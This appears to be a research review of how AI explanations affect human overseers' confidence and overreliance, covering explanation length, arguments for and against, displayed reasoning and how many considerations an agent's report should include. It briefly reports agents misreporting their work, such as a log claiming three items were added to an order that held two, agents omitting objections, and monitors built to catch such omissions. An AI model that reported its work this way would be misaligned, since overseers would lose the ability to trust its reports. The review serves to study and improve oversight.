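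People who saw both sides didn't see the AI's verdict, so they may have made fewer mistakes because they read the opposing argument or because they had no recommendation to follow.

People who were given evidence were overconfident, whatever form it took. Their average confidence in wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Wikipedia passages, which came to nearly 2,000 words, left people more confident than either kind of explanation did, whether their judgements were right or wrong. Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, because the passages were the original evidence.

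The results are also dated, because the explanations came from GPT-3.5. When people correctly rejected one of its wrong explanations, the most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. A current model would make fewer mistakes but would probably also contradict itself less, so readers would have fewer clues to the remaining mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed every group the AI's answer, so their experiment separates the effect of arguing both sides from the effect of removing the answer. They recruited 125 high school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

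| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy rates that Palod and colleagues report. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they read both sides than when they read only the argument for the answer. Both groups had a recommendation, so the opposing argument seems to have helped. But the evidence is weak, because each figure in that column is based on only about 100 judgements, and an 11-point gap could be due to chance.

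The figures reported by Palod and colleagues suggest that one-sided explanations inform people a little as well as persuade them, although the paper concludes that they persuade without informing. Compared with the answer alone, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by five. The pair of arguments raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, each by six or seven points. The summary of the reasoning also improved both, but only slightly.

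An opposing argument may also work better at some times than others. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses with a simulated AI's help. Participants rated their trust in the AI after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

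Srinivasan and Thomason then showed people reasons against the AI's advice when their trust in it was high and reasons for the advice when their trust was low. This reduced mistaken acceptances and rejections by up to 38%. The researchers had to ask people how much they trusted the AI, because they couldn't estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone. The result suggests that two overseers could respond differently to the same report because one had recently received a run of good advice.

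### What extra length does

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest test of length. In one experiment, 179 people read an AI's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers separately varied the length of the explanation and the certainty it expressed. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model and question type, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest versions, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," had about nine words and gave no reasons.

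People were more confident in the AI's answers after reading long explanations than short ones, and more confident after short explanations than after the nine-word versions. But the longer text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC for doing so was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference. The same thing happened in the example of the five diagnoses, where every rating went up by ten points but the overseer got no better at telling which diagnoses were right.

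The nine-word versions produced the least confidence, which suggests that brevity itself does not make people overconfident. The agent's message about the controller is roughly as long as the short explanations. On this evidence, expanding it to a page would make an overseer more confident in the wrong diagnosis, unless the added text included the failure rates or other evidence against that diagnosis.

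*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) interprets the finding as a mental shortcut, in which readers take a long, fluent explanation as a sign of expertise and don't check whether they have understood it. That fits the results, but Steyvers and colleagues didn't test it. Readers might instead have inferred that an AI able to give several reasons is more likely to be right. That would be sensible if wrong answers were harder to defend, but the models in this experiment gave reasons for wrong answers just as readily as for right ones.

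People were also much less confident when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The probabilities the models assigned to their answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations did so with an AUC of only about 0.6. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more successfully.

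Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't help people answer the questions themselves, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but not replace it with a better one. This matters less for an overseer, who can refuse the repair or ask for more tests if a diagnosis is doubtful.

These results are also partly dated, because the explanations came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The readers knew little about the subjects, and in the exam experiments 82% of their own answers matched the AI's. An engineer reading about a server would have more knowledge with which to judge a long explanation.

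A more recent study seems to show the same effect, but in AI models rather than people. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for non-expert readers and judged how far off various forecasts of a household's electricity use were. When the models were wrong, their confidence averaged 3.46 out of 5 if they had seen only basic data, and 3.90 if they had also seen accuracy statistics, figures for how much each input affected the forecast, and a written narrative.

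Most of that increase came from the statistics and figures. Across all judgements, right and wrong, adding the narrative raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which could be due to chance. In a second experiment, narratives written for different forecasts raised confidence about as much as the matching ones, so the judges seem to have responded more to the presence of a narrative than to its content.

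The narratives misled the AI judges more when Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting model corrupted data. The judges identified 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15% when they saw one. The narratives gave reasons for the corrupted figures, as though the figures made sense. People might react differently, but a company that uses one AI to review another's decision reports should take the result seriously.

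### Separating the answer from its explanation

An AI's recommendation can affect people before they read its explanation. To separate the effects of the two, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. People first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw its explanation, which was either a written rationale or a picture highlighting parts of the puzzle. They could change their answer and their confidence at each step.

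| Step | Correct | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate without raising their confidence. Adding an explanation raised their confidence slightly, by a fifth of a point, but did not improve their accuracy. Nobody looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so the third look itself could have caused the rise.

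In a second experiment with 100 participants, Cohen and colleagues compared ways to help people correct an AI that got four in ten puzzles wrong. People who read a written explanation replaced 16% of the AI's wrong answers with right ones. People who saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer corrected 38%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Explanations did much better in a third experiment, which used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People answered 48.5% of the questions correctly when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation written by ChatGPT-5, although the AI was right only 60% of the time. With explanations, people corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%, and accepted more of its right ones.

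A possible reason is that readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than a description of shapes against a picture. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a result consistent with this from its quiz experiments, where explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. An overseer can check "our logs show a failing controller in 1 machine in 1,000" by opening the logs, but has little to check in "the fault pattern is consistent with controller failure".

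Persuasive writing seems to matter less than one might fear. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length across the three styles.

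More persuasive explanations didn't clearly change people's accuracy or how well calibrated their confidence was, though the researchers had expected both to get worse. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, and this increase seemed at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. The style meant to be most persuasive didn't increase reliance further, possibly because readers found it unconvincing.

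Marusich and colleagues may have limited overconfidence by telling people after every decision whether they had been right, since anyone who trusted the explanations too much would soon have found out. An overseer who approves a new controller may not learn for weeks whether it was needed, and will never learn what would have happened if they had tried the cable first.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found no effect on confidence, in an experiment with about 200 people. When the AI's advice was wrong, average confidence on a seven-point scale was 5.76 with explanations of the AI's uncertainty, 5.59 with explanations of its verdict and 5.70 with no explanation. Together with the results from Marusich and colleagues, these figures suggest that adding an explanation doesn't always make people more confident. They also show that people can be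 quite confident in a decision based on wrong advice without having read an explanation.

### When the AI shows its reasoning

Many AI systems write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often see this reasoning or a summary of it. The reasoning may omit or misdescribe what produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the system reached its decision. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones. Seeing a summary, which is closer to what the main commercial systems display, made little difference to how many right or wrong answers people accepted.

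People often don't notice flaws in such reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust in the AI depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was faulty, and those who agreed and trusted more detected fewer errors. An overseer who already suspects the controller may therefore miss the errors in reasoning that supports that suspicion.

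Experience with AI may help people resist some misleading explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without such experience switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 73% of cases after reading a text explanation, compared with 37% for experienced users. But bar charts misled the experienced users in 59% of cases.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suggest why displayed reasoning might make people defer to a machine. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human thought, so readers see the system as able to think. That alone wouldn't make them defer, since people look for expertise when they need someone to calculate a drug dose, for example. Lack and colleagues argue that readers defer when they also believe the system knows more than they do, and that AI's reputation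 for superhuman ability encourages this belief.

The paper by Lack and colleagues presents an argument without an experiment, and its recommendation to discourage people from asking models for reasons for their outputs goes further than the evidence. The LSAT explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes, and an AI answer without an explanation would have left them with less to check. The paper's argument is stronger as a warning about tone. The agent could report that the controller explains both faults without adding that it had "carefully weighed every possibility", which gives the overseer no information about the server.

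### Brevity, fluency, one-sidedness or the recommendation

Brevity has the least support of these possible causes. Winikoff's short answers raised confidence, but they also differed from the long ones in content. Steyvers and colleagues varied length while controlling how certain the text sounded, and confidence rose with length.

Fluency is harder to assess because nobody compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same explanation. Marusich and colleagues came closest, and their more persuasive versions had no clear effect on calibration. Having any plausible explanation may matter more than how well it reads. That would fit the puzzle experiment, in which confidence rose after the explanation appeared, and the finding that AI judges reacted similarly to relevant and irrelevant narratives.

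The recommendation itself probably accounts for much of the overreliance. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted over half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. A wrong suggestion also halved people's chance of choosing the best exercise. But a recommendation doesn't necessarily make people more confident. In the puzzle experiment, many people changed their answers after seeing the AI's, and their average confidence stayed about the same. An overseer could therefore approve the wrong repair because the agent recommended it, then become confident about it while reading the reasons.

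One-sidedness is the cause of overconfidence that a report's author can most easily address. General research on one-sided evidence also suggests that it contributes to overconfidence, and people accepted fewer wrong answers in both experiments that gave them arguments for and against. Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 21 points in Si and colleagues' experiment, which also removed the verdict, and by 11 points in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which kept it. The tasks were too different for a precise comparison, but an agent can probably get some of the benefit while still making a recommendation.

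The drawback of arguing both sides is that people also reject more good advice. By Palod and colleagues' figures, it leads to more correct decisions than a one-sided argument only if the AI is right less than about 61% of the time, almost the same threshold as in Si and colleagues' experiment. Most agents that a company would trust with its servers are right more often than that.

The threshold changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, so it makes 19 good proposals for every bad one. Arguing both sides makes people reject about 7 more of every 100 good proposals and about 11 more of every 100 bad ones. For each bad proposal the agent makes, people therefore reject about 1.3 more good proposals (19 × 0.07) and approve about 0.11 fewer bad ones. Arguing both sides is then worthwhile only if approving a bad proposal does at least 12 times as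 much harm as rejecting a good one.

A needless six-hour outage is 12 times as long as a half-hour delay, so the controller would be close to the threshold. A repair that might erase the company's orders would be well above it, and restarting a printer would be far below it.

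## How many considerations a report should carry

An agent that presents both sides of a decision still has to choose how many considerations to include. Researchers have tested how people cope with shorter and longer explanations, but mostly in tasks such as predicting a price or checking a rule, so most of these results apply only indirectly to approving an agent's decision.

### Two inputs or eight

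*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either all eight or only two, floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some people saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the price. Both versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

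The two-input version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This worked fairly well for ordinary apartments but badly for an imaginary one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet:

(3 × $350,000) + (726 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,516,000

A real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms had sold for $649,000, and the same formula priced it at $1.19 million.

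In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at predicting its prices, by about 0.9 of the spread between individuals. But people who saw the workings of either version corrected the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the price. That gap was about a fifth of the spread between individuals, and about a third in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. (These sizes follow from the paper's test statistics.)

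The number of inputs seemed to matter less for catching the error. On ordinary apartments, though, people who saw all eight inputs with their workings made larger pricing errors than the other groups that had a model. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the result held in both experiments.

The researchers suspected that seeing the model's workings distracted people from the odd mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. To test this, they recruited another 800 people and showed some of them a message saying that the combination was unusual. Without the message, people who saw the workings again corrected the model less than those who didn't, by just over a third of the spread for each of two unusual apartments. With the message, the gap disappeared for one apartment and shrank to about a sixth of the spread for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

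An agent could likewise begin its report with whatever is unusual about the case. For example, it might first say that the controller it blames passed its last test. But the researchers knew where the model was wrong, while an agent can flag only what it detects. The researchers suggest training a second model to spot unusual cases.

These experiments show that describing how a system weighs its inputs can distract people from the inputs themselves. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, so the experiments don't show that two considerations are better than eight.

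### Estimating before seeing the answer

In the remaining experiment, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before hearing about the model. They then saw its prices and could revise their own. This time, people who saw the workings corrected the model's errors about as well as people who didn't.

Estimating first may have made people look more closely at each apartment. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to estimate first, so the comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in other ways. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's price before giving their own, and those who understood the formula would have guessed a price that was too high. That guess could have influenced their final answer.

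The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model, using a ratio called weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the controller is at fault, reads that the agent puts it at 90%, and settles on 55%. The overseer has moved 35 of the 70 points toward the agent's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. In the experiment, the weight of advice was not clearly higher for people who saw a simple model with its workings than for people who saw a complex one without them.

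Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. But in the exercise experiment described earlier, choosing first didn't reduce overreliance, perhaps because the AI then argued against the person's choice.

For the server, the overseer could read the symptoms and the three failure rates, write down the more likely diagnosis, and only then see the agent's proposal. The agent should write its argument without knowing the overseer's answer, to avoid the problem in the exercise experiment. This method would not shorten the report, because the overseer needs the failure rates to make a useful first estimate.

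### What each extra line costs

Two studies measured how much time people need for longer explanations. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) recruited 600 people to check whether recommendations of food or medicine for imaginary aliens followed from an explanation. The explanation was a list of rules, such as which foods an alien wants on a rainy weekend. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 people for a larger version with three kinds of question.

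Both studies also varied the number of new concepts. A rule might define "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and use "windy" in later lines, or it might repeat the full phrase each time.

| Change to the explanation | Extra time, Narayanan and colleagues | Extra time, Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
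| Naming concepts instead of repeating the phrase | 11.8 to 15.3 seconds | 7.9 to 13.0 seconds |

Going from two lines to ten adds about half a minute by the first study's figures and less than ten seconds by the second's. The studies agree more closely on new concepts. In both, people were faster when the explanation spelled a concept out than when it gave the concept a name.

Accuracy changed much less than time. In the medicine version of the first study, longer explanations made people slightly less accurate and new concepts made them slightly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder explanations sometimes make people think more carefully. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of length or concepts on accuracy.

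Overseers might still read ten lines less accurately than two. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 of 600 participants in one study and 367 of 900 in the other. Those participants could take longer over a harder explanation, but an overseer with thirty seconds for each approval might make more mistakes instead.

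People in the second study also struggled with "what if" questions. In the experiment on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to say whether changing one fact would alter the answer than to predict the recommendation, and their odds of being correct were only about a fifth to a quarter as high. An overseer faces a similar question when wondering whether an unmentioned drawback could reverse the decision, so it would help if the report included the answer.

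### Adding detail in stages

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked alone at first, then used four versions of an AI adviser, classifying ten images with each. The first version gave only a diagnosis. The second added the probability of each diagnosis, the third marked where a tumour might be, and the fourth showed which parts of the marked area the AI was more or less sure about.

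The clinicians found the four versions about equally demanding. Their stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale with the third version than with the first. With the fourth, it was 0.21 points higher than with the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Stress therefore didn't simply rise with detail. Everyone used the versions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the ratings.

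The paper doesn't report accuracy for each level of detail, which an overseer would most want to know. It reports that clinicians were less accurate when the AI showed high confidence, and attributes this to overreliance. But accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points when the AI showed low confidence and by only 1.5 when it showed high confidence, and the paper treats only the smaller drop as statistically significant. The two estimates should be about equally precise, so the paper has probably swapped their p-values. If so, clinicians did worse on images where the AI showed low confidence, perhaps because those images were harder.

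When people rate explanations, they often prefer full ones. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn et al., 2025) asked 698 people to imagine an AI decision that affected them, such as a refused loan, and to rank six kinds of explanation. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed every cause, to short contrastive ones, but for the refused loan they preferred to read what would have got them the loan or how they differed from a successful applicant. The rankings don't show which explanation led to better judgements. They also may not apply to overseers, who need to know whether a decision is right rather than what an applicant could change.

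Full explanations can also increase overreliance. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical software in which very detailed explanations raised trust and overreliance, while short or absent ones prevented overreliance but lowered trust. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites a finding that wordy reasoning traces can make people perform worse and misjudge how well they are doing.

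In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations detailed enough to be faithful to a complex model overload most readers, while simplified ones give a false sense of understanding. The argument is strongest for explanations of how a neural network produces its output. A report on two repairs, however, can leave out a consideration without misrepresenting the others, especially if its writer states how much the omission could matter.

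### A stopping rule

No experiment has established the best number of considerations to give a person who approves AI decisions. There may be no single best number, since Cohen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that different tasks call for different kinds of support. An agent could instead set the length of each report case by case, adding considerations, largest first, until those left out could not reverse the choice even if they all counted against it.

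Using d1, d2 and so on for the differences between two options, ordered by size and ignoring their signs, the agent stops at the first number k for which:

|d1 + … + dk| > |dk+1| + … + |dn|

Suppose ten considerations have the values +5, −4, +3, −2.5, +1, +1, −0.8, +0.6, −0.4 and +0.3, where positive numbers favour the agent's choice. They add up to a true margin of 3.2.

| Considerations shown | Latest one | Lead so far | Most the rest could subtract | Is the choice settled? |
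|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 5 | 13.6 | No |
| 2 | −4 | 1 | 9.6 | No |
| 3 | +3 | 4 | 6.6 | No |
| 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 | No |
| 5 | +1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | No |
| 6 | +1 | 3.5 | 2.1 | Yes |

A report with one consideration would suggest a margin of 5, well above the true figure, and adding a second would reduce it to only 1. With six considerations, the margin is 3.5 and the other four could reduce it by at most 2.1, so the agent can stop adding considerations.

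Closer decisions need longer reports. If the −4 were −6, the margin would be 1.2 and the agent would have to show eight considerations. For the two server repairs, the differences were +30, +21, −10 and +6. The first two add up to 51, and the other two could reduce that by at most 16, so the rule requires only the chance of curing both faults and the time offline. The report would leave out the only drawback, that the old controller could fail later. The rule guarantees that the reader knows enough to identify the better option, but not that they have seen the main objection. An agent could add the largest objection whenever the rule leaves it out.

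Computer scientists have studied a similar idea called a sufficient reason, a set of facts that guarantees a model's decision whatever the other facts are. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows how to find small sets that make the decision nearly certain, for models that add up weighted yes-or-no facts. In its example, a model has 1,000 facts and outputs yes if the total reaches 1,250. One fact adds 1,000 if true, and the others add 1 each. If every fact is true, guaranteeing a yes takes 251 facts, the large one and 250 small ones. But if the other 999 facts are each as likely to be true as false, the large one alone makes a yes more than 99.9999% certain.

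Relaxing the guarantee would shorten the ten-item report too. If each omitted consideration were equally likely to point either way, a reader could identify the right choice from three considerations about 90% of the time. But an agent's omissions may not be random, and the 90% figure would be unreliable if the agent tended to omit objections.

The method in Subercaseaux and colleagues' paper also ranks facts by how much they support the decision, so facts against it come last. From the ten considerations, it would pick +5, +3, +1 and +1. These total 10, and the other six could subtract at most 8.6, so these four are enough to prove the choice right. But all four favour the choice, and the report would omit objections worth 4 and 2.5. The shortest proof is therefore the kind of one-sided report that seems to make people overconfident. If the method ranked by size alone, the report would need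 six considerations instead of four, but it would include both objections.

The rule also assumes that the considerations count independently, that the agent has estimated their sizes correctly and that it hasn't overlooked any.

### When six considerations are too many

Six is more than many readers can relate at once, although someone who adds the values one at a time could manage.

One solution is to group the considerations under a few headings. The ten values might fall under reliability (+5, −0.8, +0.3), risk (−4, +1, −0.4) and cost (+3, −2.5, +1, +0.6). The headings total +4.5, −3.4 and +2.1, which still add up to 3.2. But whoever chooses the headings can hide the objections. If they pair +5 with −4 and +3 with −2.5, and put the rest under "other", the totals become +1, +0.5 and +1.7. All three now favour the agent's choice, although four of the ten considerations count against it.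 A company could prevent this by fixing the headings in advance.

In the studies of alien recipes, people took longer when explanations gave names to groups of conditions, which is some reason to doubt that grouping saves effort. But those names were arbitrary, whereas an overseer already knows what "cost" means. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested something closer to a decision report, comparing three summaries of an agent's work in a study with 12 people. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. The interface described earlier, which was based on that list, helped people find errors faster but barely improved their accuracy.

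Another solution is to begin with a short summary and give more detail to readers who ask for it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them, but did not test this. Readers may not ask, just as many people in one of the experiments on evaluative AI didn't always open the evidence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 software developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rough judgement, not full review.

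Readers who do ask may struggle to use what they find. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that when an agent's summary is separate from its record of actions, users have to find the relevant part and work out the connection themselves. The record can also be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, a user believed an agent's log showing that it had added three items to a food order, but the order contained only two. Linking each line of a report to independent evidence, such as the actual order or the server's logs, would help with both problems.

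The agent could also state how much the considerations it leaves out could matter: "I have omitted four smaller considerations. Even if they all counted against this choice, it would still lead by 1.4." These two sentences answer the "what if" question that people find hard, and they are more specific than the general warnings about missing information that did little in earlier experiments. But nobody seems to have tested whether a figure like this changes people's confidence or decisions. The main weakness is that the overseer can't check the figure without seeing the omitted considerations.

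A second system might be able to check it. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether automated monitors can find important choices an agent didn't bring to its user's attention, and locate the evidence for them. Such a monitor, if reliable, could catch an omitted cable that the agent's own arithmetic can't reveal.

The last option is to pass the case to a slower review, which a company might do whenever the rule needs more than four considerations. The reviewer could read all ten and rate them one by one, or follow the agent's work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested the second approach with 16 people, using an agent that divides its work into steps that users can inspect and change. Users found errors that, according to the paper, a review of the finished work would have missed. The paper concludes that oversight needs this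 kind of participation instead of better reviews afterwards, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from 16 people working on spreadsheets.

Slower review uses up the time that people hoped to save by delegating. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* notes that most oversight tools assume users have the time and motivation to inspect carefully. Extra time also doesn't guarantee better judgement. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people spent longest on the most persuasive explanations but didn't make clearly better decisions.

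A company would therefore have to choose carefully which cases to review slowly. If the agent's values are right, slow review helps little with close decisions, because the wrong choice loses few points. Choosing the worse option loses 3.2 points in the ten-item example and would lose only 0.2 if the margin were 0.2. Slower review is more useful when the values are in doubt. One sign of this is that the overseer's own first estimate differs from the agent's. In the server case, an overseer who had seen the failure rates and suspected the cable and driver would disagree with the agent before reading its case for the controller.
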